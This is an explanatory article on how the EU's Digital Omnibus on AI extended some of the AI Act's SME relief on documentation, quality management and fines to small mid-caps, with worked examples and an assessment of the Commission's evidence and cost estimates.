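# How the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI extended small-business relief under the AI Act to small mid-caps

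## The AI Act's relief for smaller firms and the definition of a small mid-cap

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. From the start it gave micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) lighter paperwork and lower maximum fines than larger companies. Since 27 July 2026 part of that relief has also covered small mid-caps (SMCs), companies that have outgrown the SME category but have fewer than 750 staff. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI ("the Regulation"), made this change. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 as COM(2025) 836 ("the proposal"), and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it with changes.

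The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends only some of the AI Act's SME measures to small mid-caps. In recital 6, the legislators undertook to extend them only "where appropriate". New Article 4, for example, obliges the Commission and the member states to help companies, "in particular SMEs", build their staff's understanding of AI, but does not mention small mid-caps. The category is also smaller than it looks, because a company normally has to count the staff and money of the group it belongs to, and the figure of 1,000 staff often given for small mid-caps belongs to a different package of laws.

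### Duties on high-risk providers, and why SMEs had relief

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or scoring creditworthiness. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Medical devices are the standard example.

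Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Before doing so, the provider has to assess and reduce the system's risks, examine the data behind it, build in logging and human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and security. It has to set all this out in technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV lists. It also has to run a quality management system, the written policies and procedures that Article 17 requires. The system then has to go through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the rules. The provider carries out this check itself for most Annex III uses, but some biometric systems and many Annex I products need a notified body, an independent organisation designated for the purpose. Once the system is in use, the provider has to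 keep monitoring it and report serious incidents.

Much of this cost does not fall with company size. A firm of forty people may need as long a file for a credit-scoring model as a large bank does, and it has fewer sales to spread the cost over. In the recitals of the 2024 Act, the legislators described the quality management system as one of the most costly obligations. They let SMEs use a simplified form for the technical documentation and let the smallest firms simplify parts of the quality management system. They also capped fines for SMEs at the lower of two ceilings, while larger companies face the higher one.

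The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the AI Act and makes smaller changes to the EU's aviation and machinery laws. Small mid-caps are a minor part of it. Its largest practical effect is to delay the main high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems because technical standards and national authorities were running late. A small mid-cap that sells recruitment software therefore won't need a technical file, simplified or otherwise, until December 2027, when it may be too large to qualify for the simplified version.

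The legislators took high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act's ordinary regime and told the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Whether mid-sized machine builders get lighter paperwork will depend on how the Commission drafts those requirements.

### The definition

The 2024 Act used the term SME without defining it in Article 3, its list of definitions. The Regulation adds definitions of both SME and SMC to that article. Article 3(14a) defines an SME by reference to Article 2 of the annex to Recommendation 2003/361/EC, the EU's standard definition for two decades. Article 3(14b) defines an SMC by reference to point 2 of the annex to Recommendation (EU) 2025/1099, which the Commission issued on 21 May 2025. Commission recommendations are not binding by themselves, but these references make the two recommendations' thresholds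 binding wherever the AI Act uses the terms.

Point 2 of the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) contains three conditions, and a company has to meet them all:

- it is not an SME;
- it employs fewer than 750 people;
- its annual turnover is at most €150 million, or its balance sheet total (the value of its assets) is at most €129 million.

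The "or" applies only within the third condition, so a company over one financial ceiling can still meet that condition by staying within the other, but a company with a headcount of 750 or more cannot qualify. The Commission gave its reasons in the Recommendation's recitals, which appear in Europalov's *Kommisjonsrekommandasjon (EU) 2025/1099 av 21. mai 2025 om definisjonen av små midcap-bedrifter* (2025), a page from a Norwegian service that tracks EU law. The Commission treats headcount as the main criterion and uses the financial ceilings to exclude companies with exceptionally large operations and assets. It considers turnover alone a poor test because trading companies naturally have higher turnover than manufacturers.

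| | SME | SMC under the AI Act | SMC under Omnibus IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | fewer than 250 | fewer than 750 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Turnover | at most €50 million | at most €150 million | at most €200 million |
| or balance sheet total | at most €43 million | at most €129 million | at most €172 million |

The limits in the middle column are three times the SME limits, and those in the right-hand column, which the AI Act does not use, are four times. A small mid-cap has no minimum headcount. For example, a firm with 90 staff, a turnover of €70 million and a balance sheet of €50 million exceeds both SME financial limits, so it is a small mid-cap.

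Two invented companies, both independent, show how the conditions combine. A company in Lyon that sells software for ranking job applicants has 420 staff, a turnover of €170 million and a balance sheet of €95 million. It has too many staff to be an SME, and its turnover is above the first SMC ceiling, but its balance sheet is below the second, so it is a small mid-cap. A company in Gdańsk that makes credit-scoring tools has a turnover of only €90 million and a balance sheet of €60 million, but the AI Act treats it as a large company because it has 780 staff.

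The third company, in Turin, develops diagnostic software for hospitals. It has 400 staff, a turnover of €80 million and a balance sheet of €55 million, so it would easily qualify on its own figures. But all its shares belong to a medical technology group with 12,000 employees, a turnover of €3 billion and a similarly large balance sheet. When the company adds the group's figures to its own, it is far over every limit.

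### Counting partners, parents and investors

The rules for adding in other companies are in points 3 and 6 of the annex, where the European Commission distinguishes between autonomous, partner and linked enterprises.

Two enterprises are linked when one controls the other. Control can mean a majority of the voting rights, the power to appoint or remove most of the board, or a dominant influence under a contract or the company's statutes. A link can run through a chain of companies or through a person. Two firms controlled by the same person are linked if they work in the same market or in adjacent ones. A company adds 100% of each linked enterprise's figures to its own.

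Two enterprises are partners if one holds at least 25% of the other's capital or votes without controlling it. A company adds a partner's staff to its own in proportion to the stake. Suppose a manufacturer with 2,000 staff owns 30% of a company with 600. The company adds 30% of 2,000, which brings it to 1,200, so it is not a small mid-cap. If the manufacturer owned 24%, the company would add nothing and stay at 600. If the manufacturer owned 30% but belonged to a group of 10,000 people, the company would add 30% of the whole group's staff, or 3,000.

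Several kinds of investor can hold 25% or more of a company without becoming its partners, as long as they do not control it. They include venture capital and private equity funds, universities, institutional investors and small local authorities, as well as "business angels" (wealthy individuals who regularly back young companies) who have invested less than €5 million in it. A company in which other public bodies control 25% or more cannot be a small mid-cap.

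The Commission went further for investment funds. Even a fund with a majority stake does not count as linked, nor do the other companies in its portfolio, provided that they all keep separate accounts and the fund has a strategy from the outset for selling its stake. The 2003 SME definition has no equivalent clause, so a start-up of 100 people with a private equity fund as majority owner can lose SME status because it has to include the fund's other holdings. The SMC definition excludes those holdings, so on a plain reading the start-up is a small mid-cap, and the extension restores some of the relief it lost because of its ownership.

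Headcount is measured in full-time equivalents over a whole year. A company with 680 full-time and 120 half-time staff has 800 people on its payroll but a headcount of 740, which is under the limit. The count includes owner-managers but not apprentices.

A company's status depends on its latest approved annual accounts, but a company that crosses a ceiling keeps its old status until it has been across for two consecutive accounting periods. If a small mid-cap has 700 staff in 2027, 780 in 2028 and 790 in 2029, it stays a small mid-cap when it closes its 2028 accounts and becomes a large company when it closes its 2029 accounts. If it has 740 staff in 2029 instead, it remains a small mid-cap. Point 4.2, which contains this rule, is clumsily drafted. It covers the "loss or acquisition" of status but mentions only ceilings that a company has "exceeded" for two periods, which makes no literal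 sense for a large company that shrinks into the category. The sensible reading is that the two-period delay applies in both directions. The annex has no special rule for takeovers, so its wording leaves unclear whether a small mid-cap that a large group has just bought keeps its status for another year.

Companies may declare their own status, subject to checks under national or EU rules.

### Whether the counting rules apply under the AI Act

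Article 3(14b) cites only point 2 of the annex, but the counting rules are in the other points. Read literally, the AI Act would let the Turin subsidiary ignore its parent and claim the relief based on its own 400 staff.

That reading is very probably wrong. Point 2 cannot work alone because it relies on the other points to define an enterprise and specify how to count part-time employees and which year's turnover matters. In recital 6, the European Parliament and Council of the EU stated that the new definition should correspond to the one in the annex, without limiting this to point 2. The Commission also wanted to exclude groups whose economic power exceeds that of a genuine small mid-cap, according to the recitals on Europalov. The SME definition has the same gap, because Article 3(14a) cites only Article 2 of the 2003 annex, while the rules on partner and linked companies come in later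 articles. Read literally, that definition would let a multinational obtain SME treatment for an AI product by placing it in a subsidiary with 200 staff.

The Commission seems to have cited point 2 of the annex as shorthand for the whole definition, including the counting rules. One respectable argument against this reading comes from Omnibus IV, a separate EU simplification package that extends SME relief in other laws. Recital 7 of the agreed text, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), requires companies to calculate their figures under "points 1 and 3-6" of the same annex, so the AI Act's silence on those points may be deliberate. But the Omnibus IV negotiators had replaced the figures in point 2 with their own, so they had to cite the counting rules separately. Deleted wording in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2025) supports this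 explanation. It shows that the Commission's original draft of Omnibus IV kept the Recommendation's figures and, like the AI Act, cited only point 2 when it defined small mid-caps for data protection law.

Recitals and drafting habits do not bind a court, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question definitively. Until it does, a subsidiary that leaves out its parent when calculating its size takes a considerable legal risk.

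### Where the figure of 1,000 staff comes from

When the Commission proposed Omnibus IV in May 2025, it used the Recommendation's limit of 750 staff. A few member states wanted a wider category, and the Council adopted their view in September 2025, as Marchal reported in *EU Member States want to broaden definition of ‘small mid-caps’*. The Council's position set the limits at 1,000 staff and either €200 million in turnover or a €172 million balance sheet. In its mandate, the Council of the EU acknowledged that the Recommendation's definition might be useful in other policy areas but asked for higher thresholds "for the purpose of this simplification exercise". Three parliamentary committees endorsed the same figures, according to the European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies*. Negotiators for the two institutions included them in the provisional deal of 9 June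 2026, which The Brussels Times described in *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms*.

Parliament adopted Omnibus IV's regulation on small mid-caps on 24 November 2026 by 572 votes to 44, with 42 abstentions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese*. As of 27 November, the Council had yet to formally adopt it, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), and there was no sign that it had done so by early December. The regulation will enter into force twenty days after publication.

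The small mid-cap texts in Omnibus IV do not change the AI Act. They amend laws on data protection, trade defence, securities prospectuses, batteries, fluorinated gases, financial markets and critical infrastructure, and in recital 7 the Council of the EU and Parliament's negotiators confined the higher thresholds to the package itself. The AI Act's limit is still fewer than 750 staff, so any summary that gives it as 1,000 is mistaken. The limits are easy to confuse because both categories have the same name. European Parliament Research, for instance, presented small mid-caps as a new category of company with fewer than 1,000 employees four months after the AI Act had acquired its narrower one. Once Omnibus IV is in force, an independent company with 850 staff and a turnover of €120 million will count as a small mid-cap when it draws up a prospectus, but as a large company when it documents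 a high-risk AI system.

The higher figure could still reach the AI Act through the Recommendation. The Commission does not appear to have amended the Recommendation, but it could do so without a vote in Parliament. The Omnibus IV negotiators guarded against this by specifying the Recommendation's "original version". The AI Act's definition, in Article 3(14b), has no such wording, so one could argue that amending the Recommendation would also change the Act's thresholds. New legislation would be slower. Under the Omnibus IV text, the Commission has five years to review the thresholds and list the different definitions of small mid-caps across EU law, with the aim of aligning them further.

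The usual estimate is that the 750-staff definition covers nearly 38,000 companies. *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026), an article on the Czech news site První zprávy, attributes this figure to the Commission's original estimate for Omnibus IV and notes that the higher limits may bring in more companies. The figure of 40,000 that also circulates is probably the same estimate rounded up. Both figures include small mid-caps of every kind, from food producers to hauliers, and only a small share of them are likely to be providers of high-risk AI systems.

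## What a small mid-cap gains: documentation, quality management and fines

When the European Commission proposed extending SME relief to small mid-caps, its examples were simpler technical documentation and lighter penalties. Small mid-caps got both, but the simpler documentation depends on a form that the Commission does not appear to have published yet, and the lower ceilings on fines do not apply to prohibited practices. The Regulation changes very little for small mid-caps on quality management.

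The table compares small mid-caps with SMEs. A sandbox here is a regulator-supervised test environment where companies can try out AI systems before selling them.

| Measure | SMEs now | Small mid-caps before | Small mid-caps now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation (Article 11(1)) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quality management in proportion to size (Article 17(2)) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an explicit mention |
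| Simplified elements of quality management (Article 63) | Yes, if they have no partner or linked enterprises | No | No |
| Lower fine ceiling for prohibited practices | Yes | No | No |
| Lower fine ceiling for most other breaches and for false information | Yes | No | Yes |
| Priority in a future EU-level sandbox (Article 57(3a)) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Priority and free access in national sandboxes (Articles 58 and 62) | Yes | No | No |
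| Reduced conformity assessment fees (Article 62(2)) | Yes | No | No |
| Lower fine ceiling for providers of general-purpose models (Article 101) | No | No | No |

### Technical documentation

Under the 2024 Act, only SMEs could provide their technical documentation "in a simplified manner". The new Article 11(1) gives small mid-caps the same option. They still have to cover every element in Annex IV, including the system's design, training data, test results, risk management and monitoring plan, but they can do so on a simplified form that the Commission has to draw up.

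How much work this saves will depend on the form the Commission writes. A form can easily shorten the description of a system's design, but it can do less for test reports and records of training data, because a company needs that evidence anyway to meet the Act's other requirements. The Regulation has also made the form harder to write. The 2024 Act called for a form suited to small and micro-enterprises, but the new text requires it to suit all SMEs and small mid-caps, so the same form has to work for a start-up of six people and a company of 700.

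ACT, a technology trade association, welcomed the fact that notified bodies "must now accept" simplified documentation from small mid-caps. The duty to accept the form dates from 2024, and the Regulation let more companies rely on it. Notified bodies do not have to find the answers sufficient, and under Annex VII they can still ask for further evidence or tests before deciding whether a system complies.

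Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own products, so the outsider most likely to read their documentation is a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 11(1) does not expressly require these authorities to accept the form, although it would be hard for an authority to reject a format the Commission designed for this purpose. Authorities can also demand any other information they need to establish that the system complies.

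A medical device maker gains less, because it has to compile a single set of documentation for both the AI Act and the medical device rules, and the simplified form covers only what the AI Act requires.

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the Commission had published the form, and Article 11(1) sets no deadline. The Commission has asked for comments on a different template in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. That template is for certain deployers (organisations that use AI systems) and does not cover a provider's technical file.

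A company that chooses the simplified route must use the Commission's form and cannot write its own short version, so until the form appears, a small mid-cap has to work from the full Annex IV list. In recital 40, the European Parliament and Council of the EU called on the Commission to have its support measures ready "in due time", but recitals do not bind it to a date. The Commission does have a deadline for one part of the file, the plan by which a provider monitors its system after sale. It must publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027, and providers of any size may use them.

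The Regulation does not specify what happens to simplified documentation when a company grows too large to count as a small mid-cap. Providers have to keep their documentation up to date, and Article 11 does not expressly allow a large company to keep updating a simplified version. A company approaching 750 staff would be wise to keep the material it would need for full documentation.

### Quality management

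Article 17(1) lists thirteen things a quality management system must include, such as a compliance strategy, procedures for testing and data management, a process for reporting serious incidents, and a clear division of responsibility among managers and staff. The 2024 Act already required every provider to implement these in proportion to the size of its organisation. The new Article 17(2) keeps that rule and adds that it applies "in particular" to SMEs and small mid-caps. Providers must still respect the "degree of rigour" required for compliance.

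The amendment therefore mostly restates existing law. A company of 500 people could already argue that it did not need a compliance department like a multinational's. It can now cite a sentence that mentions small mid-caps, which may help in a dispute with a cautious auditor, but it still needs all thirteen elements of the quality management system.

Article 63 offers more relief, but not to small mid-caps. It used to let microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, meet certain elements of the quality management system in a simplified way. The Regulation extended this option to every SME that has no partner or linked enterprises. The Commission must issue guidelines on which elements an SME may simplify, again without a deadline. SMEs that use the option must still meet the Act's other duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and incident reporting, according to the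 consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

An independent company used to lose this concession at about ten staff and now loses it at about 250. A company with 260 staff that has lost its SME status cannot simplify parts of its quality management system, as one with 240 can. Nobody yet knows how much that difference will cost, because it depends on the Commission's guidelines.

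Some small mid-caps will get more from rules that apply to companies of every size. A provider that already needs a quality management system under another EU law, as medical device makers do, can build the AI Act's requirements into it. The Commission must publish guidelines on this by 1 August 2027. Banks and other financial institutions can meet most of Article 17 by following the governance rules of financial services law, but still need the AI Act's procedures for risk management, monitoring and incident reporting.

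The European Parliament and Council of the EU also told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product safety laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does. For those Annex I products, the Commission can limit AI Act duties, including documentation and quality management. A mid-sized medical device company could save more from these limits than from the Regulation's small mid-cap provisions.

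### Fines

Article 99 sets a ceiling for each of three kinds of breach. It expresses each ceiling both as a fixed amount and as a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

- €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices;
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those of high-risk providers;
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving false or incomplete information to notified bodies or national authorities.

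The AI Act caps fines at a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs. Before the Digital Omnibus, small mid-caps faced the higher cap. New Article 99(6a) keeps that cap for prohibited practices but gives them the lower one for breaches of other duties and for false information.

For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million, the maximum fine for breaching a high-risk duty falls from €15 million to €3.6 million (3 per cent of turnover). The maximum for false information falls from €7.5 million to €1.2 million (1 per cent). The maximum for prohibited practices stays at €35 million, because the higher figure still applies there and 7 per cent of turnover is €8.4 million.

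For breaches of high-risk duties, the percentage of turnover is lower than the fixed amount for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For false information, the threshold is €750 million. The percentage will therefore set the maximum fine for almost every small mid-cap. At a turnover of €150 million, the maximum fines are €4.5 million and €1.5 million, which are 70% and 80% below what a large company faces. The reduction is greater for companies with lower turnover.

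| Maximum fine | SME, turnover €50m | Small mid-cap, turnover €55m | Small mid-cap, turnover €120m | Large company, turnover €120m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €3.5m | €35m | €35m | €35m |
| High-risk and most other duties | €1.5m | €1.65m | €3.6m | €15m |
| False information | €0.5m | €0.55m | €1.2m | €7.5m |

The first two columns of figures could describe one company that grows from 240 staff and a turnover of €50 million to 260 staff and €55 million, and stays above the SME limit long enough to become a small mid-cap. Its maximum fine for breaching a high-risk duty rises by €150,000. Under the old rules it would have risen from €1.5 million to €15 million. For these breaches, the new rules provide the "smooth transition" out of SME status that the legislators said they wanted in recital 6.

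Small mid-caps do not get the lower fine ceiling for prohibited practices. When the same company's turnover rises by 10%, its maximum fine rises from €3.5 million to €35 million, almost two thirds of its annual turnover.

A mid-sized company could breach a prohibition without meaning any harm. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A supplier of interview software that claims to detect nervousness would come close to breaching that ban. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It can apply to a general image generator if this output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

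These are maximums, and actual fines may be much lower. Authorities must consider the gravity of the breach, whether it was deliberate, and the company's size and turnover. Under amended Article 99(1), member states must also take account of small mid-caps' interests and "economic viability", as they already had to for SMEs. This adds only a little, because size was already a factor for every company. But the requirement applies to all penalties, so it gives a small mid-cap an extra argument for a lower fine, even for a prohibited practice.

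The relief on fines also applies to companies that never develop a high-risk system. The 3% tier covers breaches by importers, distributors and deployers, as well as breaches of transparency duties such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. A small mid-cap retailer that uses another company's recruitment software therefore gets the lower ceiling, although it has no technical file to simplify.

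There is some doubt about whose turnover counts. Article 99 refers to the turnover of the "undertaking", which elsewhere in the Regulation refers to a group that can contain several providers. This should rarely matter, because a company normally has to include its group's figures to qualify as a small mid-cap. The exception is a company majority-owned by a private equity fund. It can leave out the fund's other holdings when it measures its size, but an authority might include them when it calculates a fine. Even then, the fine for breaching a high-risk duty could not exceed €15 million.

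Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the broad models on which others build products, get no relief from their duties as model providers. Article 101 lets the Commission fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with no exception for SMEs or small mid-caps. If the company with a turnover of €120 million developed both a general-purpose model and a recruitment tool, it could be fined up to €15 million for breaches involving the model and €3.6 million for breaches involving the tool.

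The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, will also supervise many of the AI systems that the models' developers build on them. Article 99(6a) applies to the fines it imposes in relation to those systems, but not to the periodic penalty payments it can use to force a company to cooperate. These payments can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €16,400 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €120 million.

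### Sandboxes, fees and guidance

Small mid-caps also gain priority access to an EU-level sandbox, if the AI Office decides to set one up. Few are likely to use it, because it would accept only systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

The national sandboxes, which member states must open by 2 August 2027, will matter to more companies. A participant that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act. Small mid-caps can apply, but only SMEs get priority (Article 62) and guaranteed free access (Article 58). A country could therefore charge a company of 300 people for a place that a company of 200 gets free.

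The most expensive omission for small mid-caps may be the reduction in conformity assessment fees. Article 62(2) requires reductions for SMEs in proportion to their size, their market and other indicators. A small mid-cap that needs a notified body has no right to a reduction, although the Article does not prevent the body from offering one. The omission matters most to makers of medical devices and other Annex I products.

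The remaining gains concern guidance and consideration from public bodies, and give a company nothing it could enforce in a dispute over its own product. Article 70(8) lets national authorities give guidance and advice to small mid-caps in particular, but does not oblige them to. Article 95(4) requires the AI Office and member states to consider small mid-caps' needs when they encourage voluntary codes of conduct, and Article 96(1) requires the Commission to do the same when it issues guidelines. The duty in Article 62(1) to organise training and channels for advice still singles out SMEs, although some of that help is also open to deployers and other innovators.

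### When the concessions take effect

The lower ceilings on fines already matter in practice. The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, six days after the Regulation entered into force. A small mid-cap that fails to disclose its chatbot therefore faces a maximum fine of 3% of turnover instead of €15 million. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as AI-generated.

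The documentation and quality management provisions will have no practical effect until the postponed high-risk duties begin, in December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems. Even then, a company that lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

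A small mid-cap that launches a recruitment tool in the summer of 2027 may not need a technical file until it first makes a major change to the tool's design. One that launches a new credit-scoring system in January 2028 will need the complete file before the first sale, so it will have to gather much of the evidence during 2027. If the Commission publishes the simplified form only at the end of 2027, the company will already have done most of the work the form could have saved.

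## The case for the extension and the case against it

The European Commission argues that some owners decide not to grow their companies because they would lose the relief that EU laws give SMEs. This relief exists because compliance costs weigh more on small companies. A company that passes 250 staff loses it and comes under the same rules as a multinational, although it is hardly bigger than it was a year earlier. Extending the relief to companies somewhat above 250 staff would give owners less reason to avoid growing.

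The Commission calls the sudden loss of SME benefits when a company outgrows the category a "cliff-edge". The trade agency Portugal Global wrote in *EC proposes to cut in annual administrative cost for companies*, its notice about the small mid-cap package of May 2025, that this "can discourage growth and limit competitiveness". The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, described European companies as having "Peter Pan syndrome" and wanted the Commission to extend the SME definition itself, with all its benefits, to companies with up to 500 employees. The technology trade association ACT applied the argument to the AI Act in its *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026), warning that abrupt full compliance can discourage companies from expanding in the EU.

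The Commission used a milder version in recital 4 of the proposal. It wrote that small mid-caps grow faster, innovate more and are more digitised than SMEs but face similar administrative burdens, and that they need a smooth transition out of SME status. It did not write there that the threshold stops companies from growing. There is thus an argument about growth, which depends on how owners behave, and an argument about fairness, which is that a company of 260 people has more in common with one of 240 than with one of 26,000. The fairness argument is stronger because it holds even if no owner limits growth to stay under 250 staff.

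### From the Draghi report to the proposal

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the idea political weight in a 2024 report on European competitiveness, written at the request of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025), which accompanied Omnibus IV, paraphrases the report's passage on small mid-caps. Draghi argued that EU regulation burdens SMEs and small mid-caps proportionally more than larger companies, and suggested extending the SMEs' existing relief to small mid-caps. He also observed that the EU had no agreed definition of small mid-caps and no ready statistics on them.

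The Commission had already promised a harmonised definition of small mid-caps, a dataset and a review of which SME measures it could adapt, in its SME Relief Package of September 2023. Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, also recommended in a 2024 report on the single market that EU rules distinguish mid-caps from large corporations. In January 2025 the Commission presented the Competitiveness Compass, a five-year roadmap that builds on Draghi's analysis, according to the Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*. The Recommendation defining small mid-caps and the Omnibus IV proposal followed in May. The proposal directly cited Draghi's suggestion.

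The link between Draghi and the AI Act extension is indirect. Neither the explanatory memorandum nor the recitals of the AI proposal mention Draghi. The supporting analysis, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), cites Draghi and Letta in its introduction, but only for the general point that accumulated rules have sometimes hurt competitiveness. The Commission justified the extension itself by citing Omnibus IV.

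Draghi's complaints about the AI Act concerned other issues. In his 2024 report, he pointed to unclear overlaps between the Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to Parliament's Members' Research Service (2025). In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules, according to MLex's *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR*. He also seemed unimpressed by mid-cap relief as a way to fix the GDPR. "The only change on the table so far", he complained, was easier record keeping and an extension of SME derogations to mid-caps, according to PYMNTS. The delay to the high-risk rules addresses his criticism of the AI Act much more directly than the extension does.

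### Whether the 250-staff line holds companies back

The Commission relied mainly on a study it had commissioned, Dachs, Siedschlag, Yan and colleagues' *Study to map, measure and portray the EU mid-caps landscape* (2022). The study covered companies in Orbis, a commercial company database, that had employment data for 2019 and were still active in April 2022, and it extrapolated to allow for gaps in national data. According to the Commission's May 2025 staff document, which summarised the results, mid-caps provided 13% of employment, and they grew faster and were more innovative and digitised than SMEs. About 20% of them had been SMEs three years earlier. Mid-caps interviewed for the study named regulation as one of their main difficulties, along with finding employees and coping with disrupted supply chains.

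These findings show that mid-caps matter to the economy and find paperwork burdensome, but not that the threshold deters growth. Companies with more than 250 staff are partly there because they grew quickly, so their faster growth is unsurprising. A fifth of mid-caps had recently been SMEs, which suggests that many companies grow past the threshold, but does not show how many others stopped growing before they reached it.

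The 13% figure also overstates the case for the extension, because the study counted mid-caps with up to 2,999 staff, far above the limit for small mid-caps. Companies with 250 to 499 staff provided only 6% of employment, or about 9% according to a later analysis by the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

A better test would be to look for a cluster of companies just below 250 staff, or to compare how fast companies grew before and after a law introduced a threshold there. The Commission did neither in its account of the problem in the May document. The EU's ordinary business statistics put all companies with 250 or more staff in one group, and only eight member states supplied figures for the 250 to 499 band. But the Commission acknowledged that private databases such as Orbis allow finer breakdowns, so it could at least have looked for a cluster.

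*Hidden champions, missed opportunities*, a European Investment Bank report, draws on an annual survey of 12,000 companies. According to the Commission's summary, mid-caps with 250 to 3,000 staff were more likely to invest than either SMEs or large companies. That may be a good reason to support them, but it is hard to reconcile with the growth argument's claim that outgrowing SME status badly hampers companies.

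There is no evidence yet from the AI Act itself, because its high-risk duties have not begun to apply and no company has moved from one documentation regime to the other. Companies leaving SME status would have had to cover the same Annex IV elements as before, so the change was smaller than supporters of the extension suggest. The German AI Association (2026), a trade body, called it a "sharp jump in documentation requirements". Fines changed more, since the maximum penalty for breaching a high-risk duty could rise tenfold.

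The association also argued that companies lose their flexibilities "overnight" and that a single funding round can push a company over the line. But a company that grows past the limits keeps its SME or small mid-cap status until it has exceeded them for two accounting periods. New cash alone does not end SME status either. An independent company with 180 staff and a turnover of €20 million remains an SME even if it raises €100 million, because its turnover is still under the ceiling. A funding round can matter if the investor takes control and the company has to add the investor's figures to its own. Rapid hiring is a more convincing example of how a company could outgrow the limits.

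The extension also leaves a threshold at 750 staff. If owners really do hold back from growing at 240 staff, some may now do so at 740. The incentive should be weaker there, because the remaining jump in maximum fines is smaller and far fewer companies are that size.

### How much the Commission expected to save

The European Commission estimated in its staff document on the digital package that the whole proposal would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. Only €2.5 million of the estimated savings came from extending SME relief to small mid-caps.

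| Measure in the proposal | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|
| Replacing companies' duty to train staff in AI | €222.75m |
| Delaying high-risk rules until standards are ready | €68m to €204m |
| Moving supervision of some systems to the AI Office | €3.7m |
| Extending SME relief to small mid-caps | €2.5m |
| Ending registration of systems exempt from high-risk status | €0.15m |

The extension therefore accounts for less than 1% of the total. Yet *Digital package*, the European Commission's summary of the wider package, lists savings for SMEs and small mid-caps first among ten benefits, although that item also covers changes to the Data Act. The German AI Association went further and cited savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 as a measure of the problem the AI proposal addressed, but that figure covers the entire digital package, in which changes to cookie banners are the largest recurring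 item.

The Commission calculated the €2.5 million saving by multiplying €2,000 per company by 1,250 companies. The €2,000 is 25% of the roughly €8,000 cost given in the Commission's original impact assessment for documenting a high-risk system and providing information about it. The Commission called the 25% reduction conservative, but it had no experience on which to base the figure.

The Commission's figure of 1,250 small mid-caps appears to be wrong. The Commission started from 38,000 small mid-caps and wrote that 41% of large companies use AI. It assumed that a third of the users also develop AI and that about 10% of those developers fall under the Act's requirements. These assumptions give about 520 companies and a saving of just over €1 million. Without the 41%, the result is about 1,270, so the Commission probably forgot to apply that percentage, although it applied the equivalent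 one in the same calculation for SMEs. In an annex, it also attributed the 1,250 small mid-caps to the change in Article 63, which the proposal extended only to SMEs.

The Commission may have underestimated the cost per system. The German AI Association quoted a mid-sized industrial AI company that had spent "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" on compliance. The quotation comes from anonymous interviews and includes no amount. But even if documentation cost ten times the Commission's figure, a 25% reduction for 520 companies would save only about €10 million a year.

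The Commission had little chance of learning what small mid-caps spend. For evidence on costs, it surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had promised to follow parts of the AI Act early, and received 44 responses. In the published breakdown, about half came from companies with fewer than 250 employees and the rest from companies with more than 750, with none in between.

The Commission also did not carry out an impact assessment. It said in the memorandum that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options it "could meaningfully" test and compare. That is hard to accept for this provision. The Commission could have compared its limit of 750 staff with the 499 in the EU's existing state aid definition of small mid-caps, or with the 500 that the European Policy Centre had proposed. It could also have compared lower fines with cheaper conformity assessments,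 or asked whether small mid-caps needed a simplified form at all. The staff document provides estimates and stakeholders' views but does not compare such alternatives.

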